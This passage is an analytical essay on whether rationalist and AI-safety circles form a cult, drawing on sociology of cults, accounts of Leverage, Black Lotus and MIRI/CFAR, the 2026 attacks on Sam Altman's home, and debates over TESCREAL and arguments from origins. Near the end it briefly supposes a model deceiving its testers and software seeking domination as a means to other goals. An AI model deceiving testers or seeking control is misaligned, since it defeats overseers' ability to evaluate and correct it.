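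Brennan learned most from asking what daily life had been like. People from the troubled groups remembered endless talk about psychology and about each other. One described "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from groups that had turned out well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job or scrambling thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they have a goal in the outside world that they can visibly fail to reach. Leverage fits this conclusion, because the team that helped launch a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analysed one another. Black Lotus fits less well. One member ran a crew of a dozen people building the camp and was proud of the work, but the abuse happened in the same group.

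In Brennan's account, the stakes of AI make several of these problems worse. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction may find it hard to care about an ordinary career, yet few people have the skills to work on the problem. Some who lack those skills join any project that might help. Others try to fix whatever in themselves keeps them from being useful, which leads back to the ten-hour conversations. Consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, can then justify almost any sacrifice. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no amount of their time or money was therefore too much to spend on him.

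High stakes don't have this effect on everyone. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited talented young people who believed in the same cause. One resident arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. In the mornings he told himself that "the lightcone", rationalist jargon for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health. His story counts against any simple explanation based on vulnerability or belief in AI risk, because he had both and did well.

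### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Brennan also contrasts Leverage with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR's staff work on people's minds too, but they mostly tried out new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped any that didn't seem to leave people better off. Brennan concedes that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy, but doesn't think it did so nearly as much as Leverage.

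Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017 and attended events around CFAR, had given a darker account in 2021. After a former member of Leverage described her experiences there, another commentator argued that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented such things, and that trouble typically came from a strong leader with an isolated subgroup and new norms. Taylor replied in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that this was "definitely false". She wrote that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

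Taylor describes an atmosphere of secrecy and fear. As leaders at MIRI came to expect human-level AI sooner, much of the research became secret, and managers told researchers not to ask even each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when such AI might arrive, saying that open discussion could bring it closer. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which also involved psychedelic drugs, and believed that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She asks whether this is surprising, given that people had encouraged her for more than a year to think a blog post could do the same. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had entered psychiatric hospitals.

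Her account is strong evidence of what she saw and felt, but weaker evidence of what caused it. She had left MIRI by the end of 2017, so she was no longer on the staff for much of the period she compares with Leverage. Several of the people she mentions never worked for either organisation, and she says this makes responsibility hard to assign. She also objects to the word "cult", because she thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too. She prefers Leverage in one respect, because people there could talk openly about strange psychological ideas. She writes that people who did so around MIRI and CFAR were told they were crazy.

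Brennan and Taylor can both be right, because Brennan is judging how CFAR ran its workshops and Taylor is describing the social world around two organisations. But Taylor's account makes it harder to distinguish a healthy centre from a few unhealthy offshoots.

### How a cult becomes a sect

In *The Road to Total Freedom* (1976), his study of Scientology, the British sociologist Roy Wallis argued that a cult differs from a sect in its "epistemological individualism", meaning that each member decides which parts of the teaching to accept and no one has the final word. This makes a cult fragile, because members mix its teaching with others and drift away, and its founder cannot stop them. A cult becomes a sect when someone successfully claims to be the authority on what is true, so that members must accept the whole teaching or leave.

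Wallis's main example was Dianetics, the do-it-yourself therapy that L. Ron Hubbard launched with a bestselling book in 1950. Enthusiasts set up their own groups and altered the method as they liked. Hubbard lost control of the movement, and then built Scientology around doctrine that only he could revise.

Black Lotus developed in a somewhat similar way. Its ideas were supposed to strengthen each member's own judgment, but the others thought the leader understood those ideas best, which gave him a great deal of control. According to Brennan, if a follower objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several others to talk to the objector. Three of them might tell the leader that he was in the wrong, and he would then send only the fourth, who agreed with him. The objector could easily conclude that everyone sided with the leader. The leader also dismissed respected outsiders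 as selfish or exploitative, which left members with few other people whose opinions counted.

The change remained incomplete. One former member recalled that the camp was happy when the leader was absent, so his authority seems to have been personal and never became part of how the group ran. Leverage fits Wallis's account less well, because authority there lay partly in the techniques. A belief report could override what a person had thought about their own marriage, whoever ran the session.

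Taylor reports a milder version of this near the centre of the community. When she doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon, someone told her that she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She notes that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with that way of arguing. Such appeals substitute a person's standing for an argument, but they fall well short of the behaviour of a sect, since she could and did keep disagreeing in public.

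At their worst, groups like Leverage and Black Lotus were high-demand groups, which take up much of their members' time, loyalty and private life. In that respect they resemble sects more than the loose, short-lived cults Campbell had in mind. His concept therefore explains where they found recruits and ideas better than it explains what happened once people had joined. Recruits arrived with a taste for unusual arguments and a wish to improve themselves, much as Balch and Taylor's UFO followers already believed in flying saucers. But arrangements such as sharing a house with one's employer or keeping research secret from colleagues came from the groups, not from reading the Sequences.

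The evidence for Campbell's fifth condition is mixed. New groups keep forming, and some have collapsed. Splits also produce further splits. Taylor traces LaSota's circle to people who left the community around CFAR because they thought it corrupt, and she tried to start a breakaway group of her own. People talked about demons both at Leverage and around MIRI and CFAR. But nobody has shown a regular flow of people from defunct groups into new ones, which Campbell thought essential. Interviewing the same former members ten years later would be a good way to look for it.

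### Six groups out of how many people?

Even a steady supply of abusive groups wouldn't prove that the rationalist community causes them, because any large population contains some. The question is whether rationalists have more than their share, which depends on who counts as a rationalist. Suppose there have been six groups. If rationalists are the people who attend events and know each other, there might be 5,000 of them, which gives 1.2 groups per 1,000 people. If they include people who read the blogs, there might be 100,000, and the rate falls to 0.06 per 1,000, twenty times lower. Both population figures are only illustrations.

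The number of groups is uncertain too. Counting only the three that Brennan names as harmful halves both rates, to 0.6 and 0.03. The highest and lowest estimates then differ by a factor of forty, even if everyone agrees on what happened. There is also no baseline to compare them with, because nobody keeps a register of small high-demand groups among, say, graduate students or start-up employees.

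Publicity distorts any comparison that people make from memory. Another population of 5,000 might also have produced six such groups. If journalists heard about all six rationalist groups but only one of the others, the reported rates would be 1.2 per 1,000 for rationalists and 0.2 for the other population, and rationalists would look six times worse even though the true rates were equal. One of Brennan's interviewees made this point, suggesting that abuse and even murder happen everywhere and that rationalists are merely "more interestingly dysfunctional", because people would rather read about a killing with a philosophical justification. This is a good explanation of why the Zizians are famous, but it doesn't establish that the rates are equal, which would require the same missing figures.

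Some of the people who came to harm were already in trouble when they arrived. Brennan reports that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions: mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay for a place to sleep in the Bay Area. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and the group seemed to offer safety. Some members might have fallen in with a different group if they had never heard of LessWrong. In that case the community gathers vulnerable people without making them more vulnerable. Brennan would answer that the grand promises of the Sequences attract them. That is plausible, and it would make the community partly responsible for where the harm occurs, but not for how much harm there is overall.

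The location matters as well, since California had such groups long before LessWrong. Synanon, a drug rehabilitation programme that became an authoritarian community, spread north from Santa Monica to the Bay Area and was known for long sessions in which members attacked one another's conduct. Werner Erhard started his marathon self-improvement seminars, known as est, in San Francisco in 1971. The Peoples Temple had its headquarters in the city before its members moved to Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 people died in 1978. Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre on the coast south of the Bay Area, and Circling, a practice of intense group conversation, as local examples of the same fascination with the inner life. Comparing Bay Area rationalists with those in other cities would help show whether the ideas or the place is to blame. Groups like Leverage should appear wherever people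 read the Sequences if the ideas are the cause, but should be much rarer elsewhere if the cause is the Bay Area, with its high rents, shared houses and tradition of psychological experiment.

Comparisons inside the community avoid the worst of these problems. Benton House and the troubled parts of Leverage drew on similar people with similar beliefs in the same region, so neither the size of the community nor the Bay Area itself can explain why one helped its members and the other harmed them. Brennan's claims about isolation and inward-looking psychology rest on this kind of comparison. They are the best supported in the article, although the cases are few and Brennan chose them knowing how each had turned out. The claim that rationalist ideas produce more such groups than other ideas has no comparable support. Brennan mostly follows the stronger evidence when she advises individuals to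 keep work, housing and therapy separate, have several friends who aren't rationalists, and distrust long arguments that conclude that it is acceptable to hurt someone.

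## What the label does in argument

Campbell complained in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that the media and hostile campaigners had damaged "cult" as a scientific term, and he cited Richardson's *Definitions of Cult* (1993). Richardson was more pessimistic. Some scholars had tried to save the word by combining its technical and popular meanings, but he thought this was futile. He advised scholars to avoid the word and argued that courts should not allow it in legal proceedings.

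According to San Diego State University's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, people reserve "cult" for religions they disapprove of. They say that a cult "brainwashes" its members rather than teaching them, and that the members live in a "compound" rather than a community. Anyone who accepts the word has more or less decided whether the members are worth listening to.

Campbell meant "cultic milieu" as a neutral term, but readers who don't know his definition are likely to take "cultic" as an insult. A writer can also intend it as an insult while appearing to use it in Campbell's neutral sense.

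### A quarrel on LessWrong

In a LessWrong discussion of the Zizians, one user wrote that any post about them was "utterly incomplete" unless it dealt with the "already explicitly cultic" milieu of singularitarian thought they had come from. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and want to help bring that about, and by this milieu the user meant LessWrong itself. The phrase is close to Campbell's, but the user gave no criteria for it and went from describing the group's background to accusing the whole community of being a "spiraling cult of its own", if a less extreme one.

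A moderator conceded that people often sense something unhealthy before they can explain it, and that it can be unfair to demand a full explanation in public. But the moderator still wanted some argument and engagement with specific claims, because "it's easy to toss scary sounding labels around".

Another user agreed that singularitarian ideas had influenced the Zizians but denied that this was evidence about what AI could do. The user pointed out that people once held crazy beliefs about radioactivity too. Doctors prescribed radium, enthusiasts looked forward to atomic cars, and others were sure that every reactor would be the next Chernobyl, yet reactors and bombs still worked. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Zizians discredit the idea of advanced AI, but it doesn't support the idea. Physicists could measure radioactivity whatever the radium doctors believed, and the case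 for AI risk needs its own evidence.

The most useful contribution came from a user who partly agreed with the critic. This user thought that calling all of LessWrong a cult went too far, but suggested that intense anxiety on the site had made it harder for people to look for evidence against their own views. That claim doesn't depend on the word "cult", and outsiders could investigate it, for instance by comparing how members receive reassuring and alarming results.

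### "Apocalypse cult" and "secular religion"

In April 2026 the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with 13 felonies over that attack, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that he feared human extinction, called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety denounced the attack.

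On the day of the firebombing, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Almost three years earlier, SiliconANGLE (2023) had reported his use of "apocalypse cults" for people worried about AI, so the firebombing cannot have been his reason for adopting the label.

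Andreessen's charge depends on the popular sense of "cult", in which a leader controls his followers, as Manson did with the followers he lived with. Moreno-Gama's reported connections were an author he had read or heard and a Discord chat server where people opposed to AI gathered. If he had no others, he looks more like someone who picked up ideas in Campbell's milieu than like a member of a sect. Campbell's concept therefore weakens the accusation, because a milieu has no leader who could be held responsible for his actions.

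Like Andreessen, supporters of the industry in the White House and Silicon Valley blamed AI's detractors for a climate of fear, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, names two of them, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. Wright argues that people are not morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible for it would threaten liberal democracy. He thinks it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, but says that anyone who asks must consider every plausible cause. He suggests one such cause himself, the impression that rich and powerful people are keeping arguments for regulation from getting a fair political hearing.

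The philosopher Émile Torres uses religious language about both AI "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists", who want rapid and unregulated AI development. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists imagine humans merging with technology and spreading through space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists treat the distant future as a moral priority. Torres, a former transhumanist, calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality, paradise and resurrection for people whose bodies are frozen. On this view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same tradition, despite their disagreement over AI.

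Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is highly polemical and leaves out parts of the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", that the term is new and spreading, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement. The anger may be justified, but it doesn't address Lazar's point about the missing history, and the term's spread doesn't show that it is accurate.

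In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label explains something. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything that matters in AI policy, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would notice similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Lumping people together also hides a large disagreement about facts. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to end scarcity.

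Brennan is less convincing about what divides Torres from the longtermists. At one point she attributes the division to disagreements about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within 30 years, but near the end she attributes it entirely to disagreement about what utopia should look like. Both probably matter. Campbell's concept has an advantage here because people in a milieu can share media and assumptions without sharing a creed, so nobody has to show that the seven beliefs come as a set.

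### The argument from origins

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, responded that to judge the warning "we need to understand the people who are making it". Duncan traces the loudest warnings to a single internet subculture whose alumni now staff AI companies, safety institutes and philanthropic organisations. He also describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley where nearly five hundred people contemplated the end of humanity. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, concludes that "These people shouldn't make policy" and treats everyone else in the field as a smokescreen for a core group.

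In Campbell's terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe grew in a cultic milieu.
2. Beliefs that grow in a cultic milieu are unreliable.
3. Policymakers should therefore discount the belief.

The first premise is about half right. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s. Two decades later Jack Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines keep improving themselves. Neither man belonged to a futurist subculture. Futurists later turned the idea into a vision of the singularity. Lawfare's review of a book by Becker credits Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge with having, long before ChatGPT, a loosely shared picture of what AI might do. Altman has said that Yudkowsky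 got "many of us" interested in human-level AI. So the belief didn't originate in these networks, but they gave it much of its present form and reach. Even so, only Bay Area futurism closely resembles Campbell's milieu.

Campbell's definition requires only that authorities reject the beliefs, so it doesn't support the second premise. A critic has to add that authorities usually have good reasons. They often do, and someone who knows nothing about a remedy except that doctors reject it should be wary of it. But that reason for wariness depends on the doctors' judgment, and it no longer holds if they change their minds, as many AI scientists have done about the risks of AI. People who dislike the rationalist community don't always accept the premise either. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee who describes the community in much the same insulting terms and still takes what Yudkowsky says about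 AI "quite seriously".

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true based solely on its origin. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that the embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers would do so whether or not aliens existed, so their belief is no evidence either way.

The LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* accepts this but sees some merit in the opposite view. Suppose a Mormon archaeologist announces evidence that Native Americans descend from the ancient Israelites, and another announces that Zulus descend from Aboriginal Australians. The claims sound equally odd, but the second deserves more attention. Mormon scripture gives its readers a motive to make the first claim, but nobody has an obvious motive to make the second, so that archaeologist may have found something new.

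Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A witness who is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false raises those odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. A witness who would assert it whether or not it is true leaves the chance at 10 per cent. Bias can therefore make testimony worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before. One reader of the post noted an exception for witnesses, such as habitual liars, who are more likely to assert a claim if it is false.

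Origins matter even more when many people agree. Three independent witnesses of the better kind would raise the odds to 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent. If two of them only repeat what the first told them, the odds stay at 4 to 9. Duncan has a point here. Within hours of Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten. But they aren't two independent witnesses, because they worked at the same company, in a field that a small subculture helped to create.

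It is harder to say how far to discount them. Geologists learn from the same textbooks, but their agreement still counts for more than one geologist's opinion. The discount should depend on whether each person examined the argument and would have said so if it had failed. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but people can all be sincere while relying on the same mistaken source.

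None of this affects evidence that outsiders can check. If a safety researcher reports that a model deceived its testers, someone who has never read LessWrong can run the test again. Objections to the AI-risk case can also be judged without knowing either side's cultural influences. Grba mixes remarks about science fiction and religious longing with substantive objections, for example that software built to pursue one goal has no evident reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Defenders of the AI-risk case would answer that control over resources is useful for almost any purpose, so software could seek domination as a means to another goal.

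Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) offers a more careful version of the argument from origins. It treats many policymakers' beliefs about AI as religious and concludes only that non-believers needn't defer to them as "dispassionate expertise". In its view, Catholic bioethicists make vital contributions to their field, but it helps others to know where their positions come from. The article also cites John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires citizens to justify laws in terms they can all share. A proposal based on the interests of trillions of future digital minds would have trouble meeting that standard, but a proposal for independent testing of powerful models could meet it easily, even if its drafter also believes in the digital minds.

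### What the insiders' defence answers

The LessWrong post that denies rationalism is a cult was a reply to a *New York Times* article. Its author went through the first list of ten warning signs that Google returned. The author wrote that rationalists have no leadership that demands allegiance, and that people who leave often stay on good terms with those who remain. Effective altruists have paid prizes for the best criticism of their own movement. The author conceded one sign, that followers never feel "good enough", because some members feel guilty for not being rational or altruistic enough.

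This defence is a fairly persuasive reply to the charge that the whole community is a cult in the popular sense, a controlling group. It doesn't rebut the comparison with cults in Campbell's sense, because he expected them and the milieu around them to have weak authority, blurred boundaries and easy departure. Evidence that the community has these features strengthens the resemblance. The defence also doesn't settle what happens in particular offshoots. One commenter usually answers the accusation by saying that rationalism is a secular religion that has "spawned cults".

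The checklist has its own weaknesses. A reader familiar with Mormonism applied the same ten signs from a believer's point of view, and the Mormon church passed nearly all of them. Insiders' ratings aren't always favorable, though. Using a different list of ten signs, one LessWrong user scored the Zizians at 7.5 and another scored effective altruism between 1.5 and 2.5. These scores were hunches, but they suggest that such lists can distinguish a high-demand group from a loose movement.

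### Telling analysis from polemic

Using any of these terms analytically means stating the criteria and what evidence would count against applying the term. Some replies to the LessWrong post did not meet this standard. One reader took the post's thoroughness as a sign of "religious fervour", and another suggested that a cult would also offer a reasoned defence. Rationalists could hardly have cleared themselves by keeping quiet either, so on those terms no response could have helped them.

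Comparison cases also matter, because a description of intense friendships, odd jargon and a sense of mission may fit a start-up or a political campaign just as well. Duncan's account of the Berkeley ceremony would be more informative if it also described how other people who fear a catastrophe, such as climate activists, mark the occasion.

Writers also have to apply the criteria to their own side. Andreessen's essay attacking "apocalypse cults", published on the website of his firm, a16z, calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation" to our children and our future. If a sense of cosmic importance makes a belief cultic, then his belief is cultic too. Anyone who discounts the testimony of worried researchers because of their friends should also discount that of investors because of their holdings. Wright gives the example of Brad Gerstner, who argued on a podcast that AI needs little new regulation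 and whose firm has billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres is more consistent than Andreessen, having applied "secular religion" to both doomers and accelerationists, although Brennan argues that Torres has a utopia too, one without economic growth.

Finally, an analyst doesn't treat deviance as a sign that an idea is false. Sympathisers likewise shouldn't treat rejection by experts as a sign that an idea is ahead of its time, as they sometimes do, since most rejected ideas aren't.
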